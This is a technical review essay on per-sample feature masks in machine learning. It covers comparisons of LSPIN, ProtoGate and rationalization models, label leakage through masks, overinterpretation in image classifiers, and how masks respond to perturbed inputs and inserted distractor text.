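Masking ought to help most when there are few samples and many features. Yang and colleagues tested LSPIN and LLSPIN, a version with a linear predictor, on six such datasets. LLSPIN was the most accurate of 13 methods on four of them. On five datasets, it was 27 to 35 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary neural network that received every feature, and on the sixth it was 2 points more accurate.

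Two years later, *ProtoGate* (Jiang, Margeloiu and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar comparison on seven biomedical datasets, with nearly the opposite result. The datasets each had at most 200 patients and between 2,000 and 5,966 features. Among 17 methods, the ordinary network had an average rank of 3.86 and the LASSO 5.00, ahead of REAL-X at 5.86, LSPIN at 8.29 and LLSPIN at 9.00. The ordinary network had the same design as LSPIN's predictor, so the two differed mainly in whether they selected features. LSPIN beat the ordinary network on three datasets, by at most 1.3 points, and did worse on four, by up to 20 points.

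Both papers used a toxicology dataset with 171 samples, 5,748 features and four classes of nearly equal size:

| Model | Accuracy in the LSPIN tests | Accuracy in the ProtoGate tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, all features | 62.6% | 94.5% |
| LASSO | 87.7% | 91.9% |
| REAL-X | 77.7% | 90.8% |
| LSPIN | 90.3% | 83.5% |
| LLSPIN | 92.6% | 81.7% |

Jiang and colleagues attribute the lower scores for LSPIN and LLSPIN to their use of a validation set, which left about 123 samples for training instead of 136. This plausibly explains the scores of those two methods, but not why the ordinary network scored 32 points higher with less training data. The network in the LSPIN tests was probably poorly tuned or had badly scaled inputs. If so, much of LSPIN's apparent advantage came from being compared with a weak baseline.

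The ProtoGate tests don't fairly evaluate sparse masks either, because LSPIN kept an average of 1,979 of the 5,748 features in them, and the number varied enormously. In the tests in its own paper, LSPIN kept a median of one feature.

That median of one is suspicious because LSPIN could leak the class to its predictor just by selecting a different measurement for each class. It sorted new samples into four classes with 90.3% accuracy while showing the predictor a single measurement. The selected measurements may have been that informative, but we can't rule out leakage from the accuracy alone.

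A deeper problem with the claim that fewer features mean less overfitting is that the selector can overfit too. LSPIN's predictor may receive one feature, but its selector takes all 5,748 as input and learns from the same 136 samples. The selector can fit chance patterns as easily as an ordinary network can, and it can pass what it has learned to the predictor through its choice of gates.

Jiang and colleagues' method, ProtoGate, limits which features its selector uses. A penalty pushes the weights in the selector's first layer towards zero, and when all the weights from a feature reach zero, the selector ignores that feature for every patient. It then computes a mask for each patient from the remaining features. The predictor has no trainable weights. It finds the training patients whose masked records are most similar to the new patient's and outputs their most common label.

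ProtoGate had the best average rank, 2.00, and kept about 76 features on the toxicology data. Without the penalty on the first layer, its accuracy fell on all seven datasets, including from 92.3% to 87.4% on the toxicology data. This fits the view that noise in the selector's own input does harm. Jiang and colleagues prefer the explanation that the penalty helps the model find features that matter for every sample. The experiment is compatible with both explanations.

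They also argue that a predictor without trainable weights can't learn to exploit the selector's choices. But the selector masks the training patients too, so it can still encode the label in its choice of genes. Suppose it shows gene 1 for cancer patients and gene 2 for healthy ones, and sets the other gene to 0. Two cancer patients might become (1.0, 0) and (1.2, 0), and two healthy ones (0, 1.0) and (0, 0.9). Each patient's nearest neighbour then has the same label, even if neither gene has anything to do with cancer. The training loss counts neighbours with a different label, so this arrangement lowers it.

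Jiang and colleagues checked the selected features on three synthetic datasets, each with 200 samples and 100 features. On one, LSPIN had the best accuracy of ten methods but ranked only sixth for finding the relevant features. It did far better at this in its own paper's tests, with F1 scores of at least 0.86 out of 1, but those tests had more samples and mostly fewer features. ProtoGate ranked at least as high for finding the relevant features as for accuracy on all three datasets, which is encouraging but doesn't rule out a code.

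### Cleaner data or a hidden label

Another result from Yang and colleagues looks like strong evidence that masks remove noise. They grouped images of handwritten digits with k-means, which puts similar images together without using labels. The groups matched the digits with about 55% accuracy on the full images and 97.5% after LLSPIN had masked all but about seven pixels per image. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the selected pixels are useful to other models.

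However, L2X, whose one-pixel masks encode the digit, scored 89.6% on the same test. K-means groups images that have the same open pixels, whatever those pixels contain. Yang and colleagues also measured how little the typical masks for different digits overlap, and LLSPIN scored 99 out of 100. When the masks share almost no pixels, the positions of the open pixels are enough to identify the digit. The selector was trained on the labels, so k-means may only have recovered digits that the selector had already encoded in its choice of pixels.

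Yang and colleagues suspect that TabNet, a competing method, encodes its predictions in its masks, because it selected several blank pixels and still classified 96.8% of the digits correctly.

### The argument that masking hides noise

The opposing argument is that the selector still receives the noise as input, and training rewards the selector for any pattern that lowers the error. A system can therefore keep relying on noise that no longer appears in the explanation.

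For the chest-pain patients, the selector might learn to show the heart scan when the record number ends in 7 and the X-ray otherwise. No mask would include the record number, so a developer who trusted the masks would have no reason to look for this pattern. In an ordinary model, a developer could find the same pattern by checking which columns changed the output, and then delete the record number column.

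Oosterhuis and colleagues say they believe that leakage causes overfitting, but they do not claim to have shown it. They speculate that this overfitting could explain why REAL-X was less accurate on images of digits and clothing than a method that shows the same part of every image.

REAL-X's predictor must also handle random masks, which is harder and could produce the same result. The conjecture could be tested by comparing how much accuracy each method loses between training samples and new ones, with and without leakage. Any accuracy lost to leakage is at least smaller than the accuracy lost to noise features on the synthetic data, since INVASE can leak and still did far better there than the network without selection.

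### A full stop that means "positive"

Masking can also create a pattern that the data don't contain. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, using text classifiers of the kind Lei and colleagues introduced. In one example, which they say they cherry-picked, a review praises the look of a beer. The selector passed only a full stop to the predictor, which correctly classified the review as positive.

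Full stops appear in positive and negative reviews alike, so they carry no information about the rating. But suppose there are 100 reviews of each kind, all containing full stops and commas, and the selector happens to show a full stop for 55 of the positive reviews and 45 of the negative ones, and a comma for the rest. A review shown as a full stop then has a 55% chance of being positive. Joint training can strengthen this pattern, as it can with the pixel codes for digits.

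Liu and colleagues also tested how readily a predictor learns from uninformative fragments. They trained a selector to meet only the limits on length and continuity, so it picked an essentially random 10% of each beer review. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training data, close to the accuracy of one trained on the full reviews, but it did poorly on new reviews. The full-review predictor was about 58% accurate when given the same fragments.

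The 58% may understate how much information the fragments contain, because the full-review predictor had not been trained on text cut up this way. Since this selector got no feedback from the labels, the 95% probably came from chance patterns that the predictor memorised, not from a code. The experiment is still a good counterexample to the idea that fewer features prevent overfitting, because this predictor overfitted badly on a tenth of the text.

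Liu and colleagues train a third network, the attacker, to detect false patterns. It selects words from a review that make the predictor give the wrong answer. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review and pass only that to the predictor. The attacks had a high success rate against the standard system.

The attacker is also part of the remedy. Its selections go to the predictor during training, and the loss rewards the predictor for answering 50–50 on them. Writing X for the review, Y for its true label, a for the attacker and p for the predictor, the two objectives in the two-class case are

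attacker: minimise the error of p(a(X)) against the wrong label, 1 − Y

predictor: minimise its usual error + the error of p(a(X)) against (0.5, 0.5)

One objection is that, because many reviews contain both praise and criticism, the attacker might select a real complaint from a positive review, and training would then teach the predictor to ignore complaints. Liu and colleagues reply that real praise appears at least as often in positive reviews as in negative ones. When the predictor sees praise, training therefore pushes it towards 100% positive at least as often as towards 50%, so it settles at 75% or higher and still gives the right answer.

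After this training, the attacks succeeded about half the time, which is close to chance. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the loss trains the system to give 50–50 answers on exactly these selections. A high success rate against the standard system doesn't prove that the system relied on punctuation, since some attacks may have selected real evidence for the other side.

Comparison with human annotations is more independent evidence. Liu and colleagues want to explain how text relates to its label, not how a particular model works, so agreement with annotators is a fair measure of their success. Agreement improved in all nine comparisons with the standard system on beer reviews, by up to 9 points of F1. For hotel reviews about service, F1 rose from 33.5 to 47.1, while accuracy fell from 97.5% to 97.0%. The standard system had therefore classified almost all of these hotel reviews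 correctly while selecting mostly the wrong words. Each of these text results comes from a single random seed.

### When an honest mask looks like nonsense

A sparsity penalty doesn't prevent a mask from keeping meaningless signals, because the penalty doesn't depend on whether a feature makes sense to anyone. It may even favour such signals, since keeping a few predictive pixels incurs a smaller penalty than keeping the outline of an object.

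In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) used post-hoc masks to look for these signals. Starting from a full image, they repeatedly removed the pixel whose loss least reduced a fixed classifier's confidence, until they reached a minimal set that kept confidence above a chosen level. To remain 99% confident on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the classifiers needed on average less than 5% of the pixels, and these look like scattered dots.

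They then kept exactly 5% of each image and compared three kinds of classifier with people:

| Who classified the images | Full images | Selected 5% | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |
| People | about 94% | 19.2% | not tested |

The figure for people on the selected pixels comes from four participants who each classified 100 images, and the figure for full images comes from earlier work. Carter and colleagues call it "overinterpretation" when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to people.

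The search keeps whichever pixels best preserve the classifier's own answer, so the match between the first two columns is less surprising than it looks. The match also doesn't prove that the classifier relied on those pixels when it had the whole image, since other parts of the image may have been sufficient too. The pixel sets were also specific to one network. A second ResNet18, trained the same way from a different starting point, classified only 25.8% of them correctly.

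Carter and colleagues argue that the pixels nevertheless contain real statistical signals. They trained new networks on only the selected 5% and tested them on new images masked in the same way. Accuracy was between 92.5% and 95.0%, compared with 50% to 54% for networks trained on random pixels. On ImageNet, a network trained on 10% of the pixels reached 71.4%, while one that used full images reached about 77%.

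These figures have the same weakness as ROAR scores. The new networks may have learned partly from the positions of the selected pixels, so the experiment can't show how much of the signal was in their values.

The ImageNet examples are easier to interpret. A classifier needed mostly the edge of the plate and the table around it to remain 90% confident that a photograph showed a pizza. For a traffic light, it needed pixels of sky. Across 1,000 images, the sufficient pixels were concentrated along the borders, although the object is usually near the centre. These masks are useful to a developer because they show that the classifier may mistake any round thing on a table for a pizza.

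A mask that looks wrong may accurately show what the classifier relies on. Carter and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that had learned to rely on rulers, because dermatologists place one beside a lesion they already suspect. A faithful mask for that classifier would show the ruler, and the developer could then remove rulers from the training images. A method that favours smooth regions in the middle of the picture might show the lesion instead. The doctor would then have less reason to doubt the classifier, even though it would still depend just as much on the ruler.

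A jointly trained selector could hide the same fault more thoroughly. It could detect the ruler, mask it, and reveal the darkest part of the lesion only when a ruler is present. The predictor would receive only skin, and its accuracy would remain high as long as dermatologists kept including rulers in their photographs.

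## What happens to masks when the input is perturbed or attacked

A repeated blood test may give a slightly different number, and a stranger may add a sentence to an online review. Either change can alter the prediction, the mask, both or neither. Robustness studies usually count changed predictions, but readers of the masks also need to know whether the mask changed and whether it should have.

### Four outcomes

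Suppose a chest-pain patient is 67, with a troponin of 41, a heart scan score of 5 and an X-ray score of 6. The model follows the earlier rule, so the scan counts if troponin is above 40 and the X-ray otherwise, and a score of 5 or more means high risk. The output is "high risk", and the mask keeps age and the scan. Small changes to this record can produce all four outcomes:

| Change | Prediction | Mask | What a doctor would conclude |
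|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray 6 → 5 | Holds | Holds | Nothing important changed |
| Troponin 41 → 39 | Holds | Moves to age and X-ray | The model changes its reasons arbitrarily |
| Scan 5 → 4 | Flips | Holds | The lower scan score changed the result |
| Troponin 41 → 39, X-ray 6 → 4 | Flips | Moves to age and X-ray | The X-ray alone changed the result |

The doctor is right in the first and third rows. In the other two, troponin changed the mask, and neither the old mask nor the new one shows this. In the second row, the doctor may trust the prediction less than it deserves. The fourth row is worse because the doctor gets a plausible but wrong explanation and might order another X-ray when the blood test is the one to repeat.

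With hard gates and no randomness, if the prediction flips while the mask stays the same, the cause must be a change in an input value that the mask shows. Soft gates don't guarantee this, because a gate can fall from 0.9 to 0.7, which may change the prediction, and still count as open.

The first outcome can also be falsely reassuring. Lowering troponin from 80 to 41 changes neither the mask nor the prediction, but a very small further drop would change the explanation.

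### A gate near its threshold

Suppose a system's explanation lists every feature whose gate is above 0.5, and measurement noise moves the heart scan's gate from 0.51 to 0.49. If the predictor receives the scan's score multiplied by its gate, a score of 8 becomes 3.92 instead of 4.08. The prediction will hardly change, but the scan disappears from the explanation. If the system instead rounds the gate to 0 or 1 before making the prediction, the predictor's input drops from 8 to 0, and the prediction may flip too.

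Gates far from the threshold are less likely to cross it when the input is perturbed. Naor and Lindenbaum, among others, add noise during training to push gates towards 0 or 1, and a gate at 1 has to fall by half before its feature drops off the list of selected features. But the noise doesn't limit how fast the selector's output can change, so a small change to the input may still move a gate all the way.

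When a method keeps a fixed number of features, the score a feature needs to be included depends on the scores of the others. If the mask keeps ten words and the tenth and eleventh have nearly equal scores, a small change to the input can swap them. Scores can also tie exactly. *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks that classify graphs, such as molecules, in which two groups of atoms may be interchangeable. Explainers that gave such groups equal scores still showed only one of the two in 4.8% to 36.7% of cases. A reader would naturally assume that the missing group mattered less.

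The image selector in *From Pixels to Perception* (Vandenhirtz and Vogt, 2025) divides a photograph into small regions and raises the share it may show the predictor, step by step, until the predictor reaches a confidence threshold set by the user. If the threshold is 80%, a perturbation that lowers the predictor's confidence from 80.1% to 79.9% triggers another step. The mask can then grow or rearrange even though the predictor's output has barely changed.

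### Adding distracting text

Masking might protect a model from irrelevant or hostile text, because the predictor never receives the sentences that the selector removes. Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, tested this on five tasks by comparing two selector–predictor systems, VIB and SPECTRA, with a model given the full text. All three used BERT, a pretrained language model. VIB samples its masks during training and afterwards keeps the highest-scoring words or sentences, while SPECTRA computes a sparse mask without random sampling.

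The researchers added text only after training and never changed the correct answer. Random words or an unrelated Wikipedia sentence lowered scores by only about 1 to 2 points. A sentence written to resemble the task's evidence did far more damage. For a positive beer review, it might be "The tea looks horrible." These are the scores before and after adding such a sentence, averaged over placing it at the beginning and at the end:

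| Task | Full text | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a claim (FEVER) | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| Judging an answer to a question (MultiRC) | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| Finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD) | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Rating a beer's appearance | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Rating a hotel's cleanliness | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

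The masked models' scores fell less than the full-text model's on four of the five tasks, but they also started lower on three of those. After the attack, the full-text model was still the best on SQuAD, and all three models were about equal on MultiRC. Masking clearly helped under attack only on beer reviews and, for VIB, on FEVER. On hotel reviews, the masked models did much worse than the full-text model, and SPECTRA fell almost to the 50% expected from guessing.

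In each test below, the masks kept the added distracting text more often than random masks of the same size would. On FEVER, with a budget of 40% of the sentences, VIB kept the added sentence in 56% of examples when it came first. On MultiRC, with a budget of 20%, it kept 36% of the added sentences. On hotel reviews, with a budget of 15% of the words, VIB kept 18% of the added words and SPECTRA kept 32%.

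The sentence's position had a large effect. On SQuAD, VIB's score fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the sentence came first, but only to 72.1 when it came last, so the average in the table, 56.5, describes neither case well. Chen, He and colleagues suggest that the models had learned where useful text tends to appear.

The wording of the added sentence also mattered. VIB's hotel selector, which was meant to select evidence about cleanliness, kept the adjective in "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean" 98.5% of the time. When the adjective was "old" or "new", it did so 50% of the time. The beer version kept "horrible" or "fabulous" in a sentence about tea only 20.5% of the time. The hotel selector had apparently learned which words matter, but not that they must describe the hotel.

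When a mask keeps the distraction, the reader can at least see it. If the highlighted words include "My car is dirty", the reason for a wrong rating is fairly obvious. Text left out of the mask can do harm that is harder to see. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a beer review to which someone adds the sentence about horrible tea. The selector then keeps "tea", "smell" and "grain", and the prediction becomes wrong. Because "horrible" isn't in the mask, a reader has little chance of working out what happened.

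### Why human-marked evidence didn't help

Chen, He and colleagues found that VIB was more vulnerable to distractions when they trained it on sentences marked as evidence. These were human annotations for FEVER and MultiRC and, for SQuAD, the sentences containing the answers. The loss under attack rose from 5.2 to 8.8 points on FEVER, from 1.8 to 5.0 on MultiRC, and from 20.6 to 30.0 on SQuAD.

Training on the marked sentences improved the masks on ordinary text. On MultiRC, the score for agreement with human evidence rose from 15.8 to 36.1. But the new version also kept more of the added sentences than the original did, 59% compared with 36% on MultiRC and 88% compared with 56% on FEVER. The selector probably learned from the annotations to find sentences that resemble the claim or question, and the added sentences were altered copies of these. The annotations did not train it to reject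 such copies.

With the added text, the two versions performed similarly, with scores of 81.4 and 82.6 on FEVER, 63.7 and 63.6 on MultiRC, and 56.5 each on SQuAD. The models with annotation lost more mostly because the attack removed the benefit that annotation had given them.

Training the selector to exclude inserted text worked better. The researchers added two random Wikipedia sentences to each training passage and penalised the selector for keeping them. On FEVER, this reduced the annotated version's drop in accuracy under attack from 8.8 to 3.9 points, the largest improvement in the study. VIB without annotations improved almost as much, and its accuracy under attack rose from 82.6% to 87.0%.

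The masks also improved. The share of FEVER masks that kept the evidence and excluded the added sentence rose from 32% to 65% for VIB and from 11% to 64% for the annotated version. Encouragingly, random sentences helped against text written to mislead. However, the share of VIB's masks that kept neither the evidence nor the added sentence also rose, from 12% to 25%, so part of the gain in excluding the added sentence came with lost evidence.

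### Moving the mask but not the prediction

An attacker may also want to discredit an explanation without changing the prediction. Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of attack on five selector–predictor models and five datasets, with two kinds of text encoder. They inserted five groups of five words at fixed positions in each text, using the same words for every text in a dataset, and measured how much the mask changed in the texts whose predictions stayed the same.

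Here is what happened to SPECTRA on beer reviews, compared with a hand-written sentence of the earlier kind:

| | Meaningless words | Hand-written sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.7% → 91.1% | 91.1% → 76.9% |
| Agreement with human-marked words | 38.6 → 26.9 | 38.3 → 37.0 |
| Share of the inserted words kept | 51% | 15% |
| Overlap between old and new masks | 58 | 83 |
| Overlap among human-marked words only | 83 | 91 |

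The meaningless words hardly affected accuracy, yet the mask kept about 13 of the 25. The mask measurements leave out every review whose prediction flipped, so the last column is not evidence of the opposite case, in which the prediction flips and the mask stays stable.

The last row shows that most of the human-marked words SPECTRA had selected before were still in the mask afterwards, so the predictor may have kept using the same evidence alongside irrelevant words. Other models did worse. In 57% of the affected beer reviews, the masks of RNP, the system from Lei and colleagues, shifted towards commas, full stops and other meaningless tokens. Replacing a small recurrent encoder with BERT generally made the masks more vulnerable, and training on human-marked words again failed to protect them.

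Ordinary adversarial training trains a model on altered texts so that its predictions hold. Zhang and colleagues tried it with RNP on film reviews and MultiRC and found no significant improvement in the masks. With the recurrent encoder on film reviews, the masks degraded more under attack than before. This makes sense because the training objective rewards a correct label, whichever mask supports it. The evidence covers only one model and two datasets, and a version that also penalised changes in the mask might do better.

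A person reading these texts would notice 25 words of gibberish, which limits the practical threat. The changed masks could still be accurate, because the predictor received only the words they selected, including any gibberish. The experiment shows that the model selects different words when it should select the same ones, and the mask correctly shows that change. Researchers have also successfully attacked networks that generate masks for images, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats such a network as an additional model whose validity needs checking.

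### Asking similar samples for similar masks

LSPIN's second penalty, mentioned earlier, tries to prevent such movement during training. For sample i, Yang and colleagues add

λ₂ Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ ‖mᵢ − mⱼ‖²

Here mᵢ and mⱼ are the masks of two samples, and Kᵢⱼ measures how similar their inputs are. If two patients have the masks 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0, 1, the squared difference between the masks is 2. If the patients are very similar, with K = 0.9 and λ₂ = 0.1, the term adds 0.18 to each patient's loss. If they have little in common and K = 0.01, it adds 0.002.

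The stability penalty can even favour a more complete explanation. If those two patients have troponin levels of 41 and 39, opening all four gates for both would remove the difference between their masks and show the switch. At a penalty of 0.1 per open gate, the two extra gates add 0.2 to each patient's loss. That is more than the 0.18 stability penalty they remove, so the leaking masks still have the lower loss. With λ₂ = 0.2, the stability penalty would be 0.36 and the full masks would have the lower loss. This calculation covers only one pair, whereas every patient in a real dataset has many neighbours on both sides.

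Yang and colleagues tested the term on handwritten digits. Their stability score compares each image with close neighbours in the dataset and takes the largest change in the mask relative to the change in the image, so lower is better. Their "faithfulness" score is the correlation between a pixel's importance and the loss of accuracy when they removed it:

| Method | Accuracy | Stability (lower is better) | "Faithfulness" (higher is better) |
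|---|---|---|---|
| LSPIN, without the term | 98.45% | 0.256 | 0.987 |
| LSPIN, with the term | 98.29% | 0.065 | 0.917 |
| LLSPIN, without the term | 98.26% | 0.294 | 0.950 |
| LLSPIN, with the term | 98.18% | 0.098 | 0.926 |
| INVASE | 85.07% | 0.162 | 0.864 |

The term made the masks three to four times as stable while barely reducing accuracy. The removal score fell slightly for both models. This is only weak evidence of a trade-off, because the drop is small and the score has the usual weaknesses of deletion tests. It does show that making masks more stable doesn't necessarily improve their removal score.

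### Why a stable mask can still be wrong

A mask that always shows the same pixels is perfectly stable, whichever pixels the model uses. INVASE's masks came close to this. They were more stable than those of LSPIN without the extra term, but the typical masks for different digits were nearly the same, scoring only 13 out of 100 on a measure where a higher score means less overlap.

A mask that leaks the label can also be stable. *Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation* (Liang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) describes a selector that hides the first half of the features for positive samples and the second half for negative ones, so the predictor can infer the label from which half is missing. The mask changes only if the selector classifies the sample differently, so this selector would score very well on a stability test.

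Their measurements show that a far more stable method can choose pixels that matter less to the classifier. They explained a fixed classifier that distinguished 3s from 8s, let each method choose 25 pixels, and measured how much adversarial changes to the image affected the importance scores. L2X scored 6.9, while a simple method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient scored 120; lower scores mean greater stability. But given only the selected pixels, the classifier kept its original answer for 91.4% of images with L2X and 99.5% with the gradient method. Removing those pixels left the answer unchanged for 91% of images with L2X and 68% with the gradient method.

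A selector can be stable and still preserve nearly all of the classifier's answers. The one that Liang and colleagues designed had a sensitivity of 6.1 and preserved 99.0% of the answers. They trained it alongside a second network, which was trained to predict the classifier's output from the unselected pixels, and the selector learned to leave as little information in those pixels as possible.

A faithful mask should stay the same if only hidden values change, but it may correctly change if a visible value does. For example, if troponin is visible and falls from 41 to 39, the mask for a model that follows the rule should replace the scan with the X-ray. A test that adds noise to every feature at once mixes these two cases and penalises mask changes in both.

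SUWR's selector reads only visible features, so noise in hidden features can't change the mask. Noise in a visible feature, such as a troponin value, can still change it, but the reader then sees the altered value.

### Random noise remains largely untested

Few of these experiments resemble the ordinary case, in which measurements vary a little at random and nobody is attacking the model. For networks that compute a mask for each sample, no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have added random noise to the inputs of a trained system and measured how often the masks changed. The gap covers the main kinds of model in use:

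- **Selectors for tables**, including LSPIN, INVASE, REAL-X, Hide&Seek and SUWR. Ellinson and colleagues list five experiments on Hide&Seek, and none is a test with perturbed inputs.
- **Image selectors**. Vandenhirtz and Vogt measure accuracy, overlap with the object, and the effect of adding or deleting pixels.
- **Masks trained with a reconstruction term**, such as those of IDC and TANDEM.

In recent work, Suhail and colleagues put random noise outside the mask, and Bassan and colleagues train against worst-case changes to hidden features. Both methods test sufficiency with the mask held fixed. Neither runs the selector again on the changed input to check whether it would still choose the same features. The attacker that Liu and colleagues use to find false correlations doesn't test this either, because it selects different words from an unchanged review.

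Other studies use masks shared by many samples. *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) selects features for the model as a whole, using worst-case changes to the input during training to remove features whose contribution is unstable. In *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) look for a region of inputs that produces a given kind of output, and for the few features that define that region. They test robustness, but a stable mask for a region is little evidence that two similar patients inside it would get the same individual explanation.

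A proper noise test would also need a baseline, because masks can change even when the input doesn't. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025) reports that when one graph explainer was run five times, on average 36.8% to 76.9% of the connections in the explanation differed between runs, depending on the setting. If retraining a selector on the same data changes its masks that much, a user comparing two patients' masks should first check that both came from the same trained model.
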